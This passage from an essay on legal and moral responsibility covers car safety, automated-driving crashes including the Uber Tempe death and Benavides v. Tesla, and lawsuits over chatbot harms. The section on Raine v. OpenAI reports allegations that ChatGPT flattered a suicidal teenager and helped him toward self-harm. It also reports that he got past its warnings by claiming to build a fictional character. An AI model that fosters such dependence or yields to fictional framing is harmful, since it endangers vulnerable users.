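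Peltzman's idea fits the evidence better for features that drivers can feel. In the 1980s, researchers followed a Munich taxi fleet in which some cars had antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking in a hard stop. The taxis with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and their drivers braked harder and drove less cautiously. In his list of life-saving technologies, Kahane credits disc brakes and stability control but not antilock brakes in cars.

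Pedestrian deaths fell from 7,025 in 1984 to 4,763 in 2000, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), while seat belt use rose. This is evidence against the claim that drivers cancel out all the benefits of belts by driving more recklessly, because much more reckless driving should have killed more pedestrians. People may have walked less in those years, so the decline does not rule out a small increase in recklessness, but it is hard to reconcile with a large one.

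### Did America back the wrong remedy?

Leonard Evans, a physicist who had worked at General Motors for over 30 years, accepted that vehicle design mattered but thought driver behaviour mattered far more. In *Traffic Safety* (2004) he compared the United States with three similar countries. Between 1979 and 2002, road deaths fell by 46% in Britain, 50% in Canada and 51% in Australia, but only by 16% in the United States. He blamed Americans' preoccupation with vehicles, and with suing their manufacturers, for drawing attention away from belt laws, speeding and drink-driving.

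The journalist Malcolm Gladwell had made a similar case in *Wrong Turn*, a 2001 *New Yorker* article. He argued that Haddon, Nader and their allies spent years fighting for air bags because they were sure nobody could change drivers. Meanwhile, other countries passed laws requiring people to wear the seat belts they already had. The Australian state of Victoria did so in 1970 and Ontario in 1976.

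The jump in lives saved after 1984 supports them. As American belt laws took effect, the number of lives saved each year rose by about 6,500 by 1988. Even half of that increase, achieved ten years earlier, would have saved over 30,000 people. Haddon had good evidence that advertising did not persuade people to wear belts, but that was not evidence that a law would fail too. By his own method, he should have kept the option open, since a belt law fits into the matrix as easily as an air bag does.

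Evans's comparison is weaker evidence about why the United States fell behind. Americans drove 87% further in 2002 than in 1979, and their death rate per mile fell by 55%, so the change in total deaths makes American roads look worse than they were. The other countries also differed from the United States in speed limits, policing, cities and public transport. Their cars were improving too, so their success does not show that belt laws work without good design.

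It is also unclear whether Americans would have accepted belt laws any earlier. In 1974 they had forced Congress to get rid of a device that kept a car from starting unless the seat belts were fastened. States began to pass belt laws after Dole threatened the industry with automatic protection, so the campaign for air bags helped produce the laws that Gladwell thought it had delayed. Evans and Gladwell were right that many people died because of the delay, but the country did not have to choose between belt laws and air bags.

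### Drink-driving laws

Drink-driving laws give a clearer test of whether governments can make drivers safer, because they target the driver and leave the car unchanged. Britain began roadside breath tests in October 1967. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that deaths and serious injuries fell sharply on weekend nights, when many people drink, but hardly changed during commuting hours, when few do. Better cars or bad weather are therefore unlikely to explain the fall. The effect later faded, and Ross thought drivers had discovered how rarely the police tested anyone.

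Several American laws also worked. Ruth Shults and colleagues reviewed the research in 2001 and found that lowering the legal blood-alcohol limit from 0.10% to 0.08% typically reduced alcohol-related deaths by about 7%, while police checkpoints typically reduced alcohol-related crashes by about 20%. These are averages across studies of mixed quality, but most of the studies found reductions.

Nationally, the share of road deaths that involved an alcohol-impaired driver fell from more than 40% in 1984 to 31% in 2012. If it had stayed at 40% and other road deaths had been the same, about 5,000 more people would have died in 2012, more than the number of lives Kahane credits air bags with saving that year. This estimate is rough, and some of the decline came from an ageing population and from women doing more of the driving. The comparison with air bags is also between a whole social change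 and a single device.

Progress has since slowed. Crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver killed 11,904 people in 2024, about 30% of all road deaths.

### Where the 94% figure comes from

Companies and officials have often claimed that human error causes 94% of crashes. The figure comes from an NHTSA survey in which investigators examined 5,470 American crashes between 2005 and 2007 and gave each crash a single "critical reason". In a two-page summary from 2015, the agency's Santokh Singh assigned this reason to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%. The reason was unknown in the rest.

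The critical reason was the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable, and it was often the last failure in a chain. The summary warned readers not to treat it as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. The driver is usually the last person who could have prevented the crash, so a method that looks for the last failure will usually find a failure by the driver.

If a woman turning left at dusk across six lanes of fast traffic misjudges the gap and crashes, the critical reason is her misjudgement. The city may have refused for years to put a traffic light there, and her car's thick windscreen pillar may have hidden the other vehicle, but each crash gets only one critical reason. The figure also leaves out everything that determines how badly she is hurt. It has the same weakness as the 1950s claims that drivers caused 85% or 90% of accidents.

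In 2022, Jennifer Homendy urged the Department of Transportation to stop using the number. Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigates major accidents. She said the number was inaccurate and relieved everyone but drivers, including the department itself, of responsibility. She objected that people took it to mean that nothing else needed fixing, though she did not deny that drivers make mistakes in most crashes.

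Removing the driver would not necessarily prevent 94% of crashes either. In 2020, IIHS researchers used the same survey to estimate that automated cars would prevent only about a third of crashes if their only advantages over human drivers were better vision and never being drunk, tired or ill. They would also have to drive at safer speeds and manoeuvre more safely than people do to prevent most of the others.

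### Who has to act when road users fail?

In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy with the long-term goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured on the roads. Its premise is that people will always make mistakes, so the road system's designers must keep crash forces within what a body can survive. De Haven and Haddon had argued much the same about cars, and Sweden applied the idea to the whole road system.

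Claes Tingvall, who led the policy, and Narelle Haworth set out its rule for sharing responsibility in *Vision Zero: An Ethical Approach to Safety and Mobility* (1999). Designers are ultimately responsible for the safety of the system, and road users are responsible for following its rules. If users break the rules because they do not know them, do not accept them or cannot follow them, and people could get hurt, the responsibility returns to the designers, who must take further steps.

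Suppose drivers keep speeding past a school. The police can fine them, and each driver is still to blame. But if the fines don't work, the city has to narrow the road, build a raised crossing or find another measure that works. The rule therefore separates blame from the duty to prevent the next injury.

Sweden has put cable barriers down the middle of some rural roads, with a second lane that alternates between the two directions so drivers can overtake. Drivers still drift out of their lane, but they hit the cable instead of an oncoming lorry. Swedish researchers found that deaths on these roads fell by roughly three-quarters.

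The national results are harder to interpret. Swedish road deaths fell 59%, from 541 in 1997 to 221 in 2019. But they were already falling before 1997, and British deaths fell 51% over the same period without a national Vision Zero policy. Sweden has also repeatedly missed its interim targets. The evidence for particular measures, such as the cable barriers, is stronger than the evidence that adopting Vision Zero itself reduced deaths.

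The United States adopted a related method, the Safe System approach, in its national road safety strategy of January 2022. Under its principle, according to a statement reproduced by Rutgers CAIT, a transport research centre, everyone who designs, builds, operates or uses the roads shares responsibility. This is vaguer than the Swedish rule, because Tingvall and Haworth specify who has to act next. If everyone shares responsibility, a city and a car company can each wait for the other to act, or for drivers to improve.

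American road deaths have fallen since then, from 42,721 in 2022 to an estimated 36,640 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that they fell by another 2.5% in the first half of 2026, to 16,750. But the decline began within months of the new strategy, before many roads could have been rebuilt, and the 2025 total was about the same as in 2019. Much of the improvement so far may be a reversal of the rise that began during the pandemic.

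### The people outside the car

Kahane estimates that vehicle technology had saved 613,501 people by 2012, and that only 2,935 of them, about one in 200, were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Most of the devices he counted protect people inside the vehicle, and the few that helped anyone else were mainly better brakes and stability control. His estimate leaves out safer roads, and it came too early to count automatic braking systems that detect pedestrians.

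| Year | Vehicle occupants killed | Pedestrians killed | Motorcyclists killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 30,785 | 7,516 | 3,189 |
| 2009 | 23,447 | 4,109 | 4,469 |
| 2022 | 25,500 | 7,593 | 6,251 |
| 2024 | 22,713 | 7,080 | 6,228 |

The figures come from IIHS, and the first column counts vehicle occupants other than those in large trucks and buses. Deaths among these occupants fell by 26% between 1975 and 2024. Pedestrian deaths fell by only 6%, and motorcyclist deaths nearly doubled. Pedestrian deaths had fallen much further by 2009, but they rose by 85% over the next 13 years.

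*Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) projects 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025, using state counts that run slightly higher than the federal ones. That is 7% fewer than in 2024 and the third fall in a row, but 5% more than in 2019. Pedestrians made up 18% of all road deaths in 2024.

Bigger vehicles are probably part of the reason. Jackson and colleagues cite an IIHS study in which tall, blunt front ends raised a pedestrian's risk of death by 43.6% compared with low, sloping ones. Light trucks, which include SUVs and pickups, are now driven nearly twice as many miles as cars. Their occupants die at a rate of 0.63 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.05 in cars, although some of that difference may come from who drives them and where. A buyer who chooses a tall vehicle to protect their family may therefore be increasing the danger to pedestrians.

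Vehicle size is only part of the explanation. Some states told Jackson and colleagues that more pedestrian crashes were happening on fast rural roads, and 27% of the pedestrians aged 14 or over who died in 2024 had a blood-alcohol level of at least 0.08%. A campaign against drunk walking would have the same problem as the old campaigns against jaywalking, because it would leave the road and the front of the car unchanged.

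Manufacturers have less reason to protect pedestrians, who do not choose or pay for the car that hits them. European rules have required tests of how car fronts treat pedestrians since 2005, but NHTSA did not propose a comparable American standard until 2024. The agency also planned to include in its five-star safety ratings systems that help drivers avoid hitting pedestrians. According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), it postponed the change to the 2027 model year after car companies asked for more time.

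## Who is blamed when a driver and an automated system share control?

In a partly automated car, software steers and controls the speed, while the driver has to watch the road and step in if the software makes a mistake. When both fail, the manufacturer can say that the driver had agreed to pay attention, and the driver can say that the car was doing the driving.

### Why people are bad at watching machines

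Watching a machine that nearly always works is difficult. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move in steps around a blank clock face and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Lisanne Bainbridge, another psychologist, argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. The operator gets less practice but has to take over when something happens that the machine can't handle.

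Drivers also learn from experience. If a system makes one dangerous mistake every 5,000 miles, someone who drives 50 miles a day will go about 100 days between mistakes, and every trip without one makes it seem safer to look away.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the federal regulator NHTSA found a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority" in Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In other words, the car did enough of the driving for people to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive.

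### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes most of the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the system but also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

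Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She objects to investigations that stop at the operator's error, as the police did when they recorded a driver's traffic violation. But her concept doesn't show how much blame an operator deserves, even though someone who acts on false readings has a better excuse than someone who isn't looking.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo hit and killed her. Uber was using the car to test its self-driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to monitor the system and take over in an emergency.

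The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported its findings in November 2019. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid reacting to false alarms. It had also disabled Volvo's automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

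Vasquez was looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The Board thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named her inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing too little about drivers' complacency. The company filmed its safety drivers but rarely checked the recordings, and a few months before the crash it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

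Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description, because watching the road was her whole job and she could have done it. But Uber's decisions made a lapse more likely and more dangerous, and she was the only one a criminal court punished.

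### Do people let the machine off lightly?

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested how people divide blame when a person and a machine share control of a car. The researchers asked Americans online about imaginary cars with a main driver and a backup, whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a person or a machine. In one story, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the backup did nothing, so both made a mistake. In another, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into a pedestrian. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on a 100-point scale, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

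When only the backup made a mistake, people blamed machines about as much as humans. In the first study, with 786 participants, a machine that swerved into a pedestrian scored 84 for blame, and a person who did the same scored 87.

The results were different when both the driver and the automated system made a mistake. The second study, with 779 participants, compared cars with shared control to cars that had one driver. These are the average ratings after a car failed to avoid a pedestrian in its path.

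| Who was driving | Car or its maker | Person in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 36.3 | 75.7 |
| Person, with a machine as backup | 48.5 | 72.8 |
| Machine, with a person as backup | 59.5 | 70.2 |
| Machine alone | 75.6 | 32.6 |

Making the person a backup raised their blame rating by almost 38 points, which is reasonable because they now had a duty to step in and didn't. But the machine's blame rating fell by 16 points, although its driving was just as bad.

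In the first study, a machine scored 68 when its backup was another machine but only 57 when its backup was a human, which suggests that people didn't treat just any backup as a partial excuse. Participants also rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference. The difference disappeared in a third study, in which 973 people read about drivers who had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

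Awad and colleagues feared that juries would excuse manufacturers whenever the driver had also made a mistake. They compared this with the years before manufacturers had a legal duty to design for crashes, and suggested that federal rules might again be necessary. Their history is a little too simple, because the judges in *Larsen* accepted that duty without a statute requiring them to.

The researchers collected these answers in 2017, before the Tempe crash, when few people had used such a car. More recent experiments on other kinds of AI fit part of the pattern. In Carro and Lagnado's hacking experiment, people also blamed a system that went wrong by itself. Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors moved blame from the AI to users and victims, which suggests that court rules may add to any leniency people already show. Neither study involved a driver sharing control with a car.

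### The crash on Card Sound Road

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury had to divide blame between a driver and the maker of his car's automated system. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

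According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe, a pedestrian and the edge of the road, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed a visual alert.

McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking. He accepted that it was his job to stop at signs. But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

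In the three months he had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts", which are suspensions of Autopilot for inattentive driving. He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On his last trip he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

### What each side argued

The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides's family, said that Autopilot had three design defects: drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for, it checked for hands on the wheel when a camera could have checked whether the driver was watching the road, and it did not brake for obstacles outside the car's lane. They also said that Tesla had given inadequate warnings.

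Their evidence on the first defect was good. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and Tesla had not responded.

The plaintiffs also blamed Tesla's publicity. Two days before the crash, its chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted that by the next year at the latest, human intervention would make the car less safe. There was no evidence that McGee had heard any of Musk's claims. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. That is only 7%, but at that rate, 7,000 of 100,000 buyers would be mistaken.

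In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash by speeding, looking away and overriding the car's safety features. It said no car could have prevented the crash in 2019. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded that drivers use phones in ordinary cars, and that McGee might have been distracted even without Autopilot. One of them, Mary Cummings, had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people.

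Those concessions seriously weaken the claim that Autopilot helped cause the crash, because nobody can know whether McGee would have reached for his phone in an ordinary car. They do less to show that the design was reasonable. Tesla objected that the experts had not found a comparable 2019 car with all three features they wanted. But Super Cruise, which General Motors had sold since 2017, had two of them. It worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road.

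McGee had pressed the accelerator no more than 20%, and both sides agreed that Autopilot stayed on to some degree, so it is also too simple to say that he had overridden it. They disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic brakes. In a Texas crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home, by contrast, the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which the NTSB found "overrode" the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

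Judge Beth Bloom let the design claims go to trial. She thought a jury could find that stricter limits on where Autopilot worked might have reduced foreseeable misuse, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary by the law firm WSHB.

### From $129 million to $243 million

In its August 1, 2025 verdict, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

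The jurors valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33% share of the losses was $42.57 million. The jurors also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Tesla therefore owed $242.57 million, more than four-fifths of it in punitive damages. The plaintiffs couldn't collect McGee's $86.43 million share of the losses from Tesla.

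Converted to percentages, the online ratings for a machine with a human backup assign 54% of the blame to the person and 46% to the machine. The jury assigned the driver a larger share, perhaps because McGee was also speeding. But it still held Tesla partly responsible, although Awad and colleagues had feared that juries would clear the manufacturer in such cases. One verdict can't show what juries usually do, and Tesla had won two earlier Autopilot trials in California.

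Before the trial, Tesla rejected an offer to settle for $60 million (Electrek, *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*, 2026). It later asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, partly because the jury had heard what it called a false story about a cover-up of crash data. In October 2025 she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

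Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public on February 20, 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal, No. 26-10858, as pending.

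### Tesla's supporters and their critics

On July 9, 2026, four business groups filed the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) in support of Tesla. They argue that the missing features were not standard in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them. They also warn that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake when nothing is in its way and cause a crash behind it. This trade-off is real, and Uber had delayed its emergency braking for a similar reason. But the trade-off applies only to the third alleged defect.

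The groups also say that the verdict punishes innovation. The plaintiffs claimed that a car with Autopilot needs a camera to watch the driver, but not that every car does. Tesla could therefore have reduced its risk by leaving out driver-assistance features, which the groups say could save thousands of lives.

Drivers are more tempted to look away when a car steers itself than in an ordinary car, so its maker can fairly be expected to take extra precautions. The safety benefit is also less certain for Autopilot's steering than for automatic emergency braking. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

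The groups say that everyone knows running a stop sign while looking for a phone is dangerous, and that more warnings would only teach people to ignore them. But if people do ignore warnings, that is a reason to change the design.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, argues only against the punitive damages. It says courts should not award them if a manufacturer met industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than someone else. The last condition would protect manufacturers in most cases of shared control if juries usually put most of the blame on the driver. The foundation also cites *Schemel*, the 1967 case about the Impala that could reach 115 mph. But Schemel wanted to limit how fast every buyer's car could go, whereas the *Benavides* plaintiffs wanted Tesla to enforce a restriction already in its manual.

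Tesla's supporters can cite a February 2025 ruling in which a Florida appeals court barred punitive damages over the death of another Tesla driver (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). The court held that his widow had not shown that Tesla probably knew its system would cause death or serious injury. Federal judges applying Florida law normally follow such rulings, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls the facts of the two cases nearly identical.

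The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. If it does neither, they want it to remove or at least reduce the punitive damages. They argue that excessive awards deter useful innovation. A bill in Florida's senate would have limited manufacturers' liability for driver-assistance systems, but it died in committee in March 2026.

Brett Schreiber, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, replied to Tesla's motion in 2025 that the jury had correctly found "shared responsibility". He said McGee's fault did not cancel out the role of Autopilot and Tesla's claims about it (*Tesla challenges $243 million verdict in Autopilot death trial*).

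The dispute over the amount is partly about how to apply Florida's cap on punitive damages. The cap is three times compensatory damages. Bloom measured the award against the full $129 million in compensatory damages, so $200 million was well within the limit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the court to count only Tesla's share. Otherwise, it says, a company that was 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. This is one of Tesla's better arguments because, in a 2023 tobacco case the Chamber cites, Florida's supreme court used the reduced compensatory figure to judge whether an award was proportionate.

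| Result of the appeal | Compensation | Punishment | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Punishment capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punishment capped at Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | $0 | $42.57 million |
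| Tesla wins on liability | $0 | $0 | $0 |

### Why an injured driver could get nothing

Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, but most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves, according to Marquette University Law School. In most states, a driver with McGee's share of the blame would recover no damages.

Suppose a similar crash costs a bystander and the driver $1 million each, and a jury again assigns 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to the manufacturer. The bystander, who did nothing wrong, can collect $330,000 from the manufacturer. The driver gets nothing in Florida, which since 2023 has barred claims by people who are mostly at fault. In California, which only reduces the award, the driver would also get $330,000 for the same defect in the same car.

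Under a rule like Florida's, the driver's 54% share of the blame in the second online experiment would be enough to bar a claim. If participants had rated the machine as harshly as they did when it drove alone, the driver's share would have been 48%, and the manufacturer would have owed $520,000. Volunteers' ratings are not verdicts, but they show how modest leniency towards machines could determine whether an injured driver gets about half of the loss or nothing.

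Juries may not get many chances to divide the blame, because cases can settle before trial. In February 2023 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine on a California motorway at about 70 miles an hour, killing the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and badly injuring his brother in the passenger seat. The judge in the resulting lawsuit ruled that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go ahead. Tesla settled on confidential terms in September 2026, before the case reached a jury, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

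## What are courts being asked to decide about chatbot harms?

Chatbot lawsuits repeat the dispute in *Benavides*, except that the harm comes from a conversation the user helps write. Families claim that a dangerous design contributed to a death. The companies reply that the user broke the rules, or that the death would have happened anyway. The two main defendants, OpenAI and Character Technologies, develop and deploy their own chatbots.

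A family that sues over a defective design usually has to show that the chatbot is a product, that the company could foresee this kind of use, and that a safer design was feasible. It must also prove that the design contributed to the harm. A negligence claim does not require the chatbot to be a product, which is one reason to bring both claims. The latest reports, mostly from October 2026, show no verdict in any of these cases.

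| Case | Who was harmed | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | A user aged 16 | OpenAI answered in November 2025; unresolved |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A user aged 14 | Most claims survived in May 2025; settled in January 2026 |
| The Nelson case | A user aged 19 | Filed in May 2026; unresolved |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | Consumers in Florida | Filed in June 2026; unresolved |
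| Florida State University shooting suits | People whom a ChatGPT user attacked, and their families | OpenAI asked for one dismissal in September 2026; no reported ruling |

In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy agreed to group 12 other suits against OpenAI for joint handling, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) is headed "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but the heading does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that lawyers filed four more suits on October 14 and expect them to join the group.

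### The Raines' design claims

Adam Raine, a Californian schoolboy, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, set out the design claims in the *First Amended Complaint*. They say Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and that it became his closest confidant within months. No jury has heard the evidence for these allegations.

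The Raines say that OpenAI removed a safeguard. In 2022 the company programmed ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, it replaced the refusal with an instruction to let users who brought up self-harm feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care instead. OpenAI still instructed the model not to encourage self-harm, but the Raines argue that the model could not reliably follow that instruction while also having to keep the conversation going.

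They also object to features that made ChatGPT feel like a friend, including its memory for personal details and its tendency to agree with the user. They say OpenAI ignored its own warnings. Its monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

California has two tests for a defective design, and the Raines rely on both. Under the first, they say an ordinary consumer would not expect a chatbot to win a child's trust and then help him harm himself. Under the second, they say the risks of the design outweighed its benefits because a safer one was available. ChatGPT used to refuse requests for help with self-harm, and it still refused some requests for copyrighted material.

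This is good evidence that a refusal was feasible, much as General Motors' other cars were evidence in *Evans* that side rails were feasible. It is weaker evidence that a refusal would have been safer, because someone in a crisis may take a flat refusal as one more rejection and look for answers elsewhere. The Raines cite an open letter in which a group of clinicians recommended instead that ChatGPT tell a suicidal user that it is not human and cannot give the support they need, and direct them to a trusted person or a crisis line. A jury would need expert evidence to compare these designs.

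The Raines also point out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, after OpenAI changed its instructions in February. That timing fits their account, but his condition was getting worse in the same months, which could also explain why he wrote more.

### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI claimed that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Carrier Management, 2025). According to OpenAI, the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It says he told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he asked for help had ignored him. OpenAI also says he got information about suicide from other sources, including another AI service.

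The company also says that Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm, PC Gamer reports. Under its terms of use, people under 18 need a parent's consent, and nobody may ask about self-harm. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* lists comparative fault and Section 230 among the company's other defences.

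The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's first complaint had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

OpenAI's terms of use are a weak defence on their own, because in California misuse can be a complete defence only if it was unforeseeable. A company that forbids a use has already thought of it, so the ban on self-harm questions is evidence against OpenAI's claim that nobody could have foreseen them. The terms could still affect comparative fault. OpenAI says Adam got past some of ChatGPT's warnings by pretending he was building a fictional character, and a jury might assign him part of the blame for that.

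The referrals are better evidence for OpenAI because they show that the safeguards did something, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger. The counts of more than 100 referrals and 377 flagged messages can both be accurate, and together they support the Raines' argument that OpenAI should have designed a stronger response for a user who kept returning to the subject. Tesla had a similar problem with George McGee, whose car had suspended Autopilot 23 times without changing how he drove.

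Section 230 is a US law that shields websites, such as forums, from liability for what other people post. It covers ChatGPT's replies less clearly, because they are new text generated by OpenAI's own model. OpenAI could argue that each reply depends on the user's prompt and on other people's writing in the training data. There is no reported ruling on this point in *Raine*.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

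Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a character on Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which she said had helped develop the technology. The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims.

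On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Futurism reports. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. But she said only that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage". According to the Free Speech Center, she also held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, so it could still use that defence later in the case.

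Conway let the product liability claims go ahead too. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. A missing age check would be a defect in the app, whereas an offensive remark by a character might count as expression. A supporter's account, *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, describes the ruling more broadly, as a decision that the chatbot is a product.

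As in *Larsen*, the judge had to assume the plaintiff's account was true. She made no final finding on whether Sewell's use was foreseeable, whether a safer design existed, or whether the design caused his death. She dismissed one claim, which alleged intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Free-speech advocates think the judge got the main point wrong. FIRE, a group that defends free expression, argues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that her analysis was cursory and that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope". The defendants had no automatic right to appeal immediately, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle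 in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

The critics have a point, because people read a chatbot's replies as language, and courts are wary of punishing someone for publishing dangerous ideas. But the objection applies to some safety measures more than others. A company can check ages or alert a parent without restricting what an adult may read. The Raines' preferred remedy, a refusal to discuss self-harm, limits the content of the conversation, so it is more open to a free-speech defence.

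### The drug advice in the Nelson case

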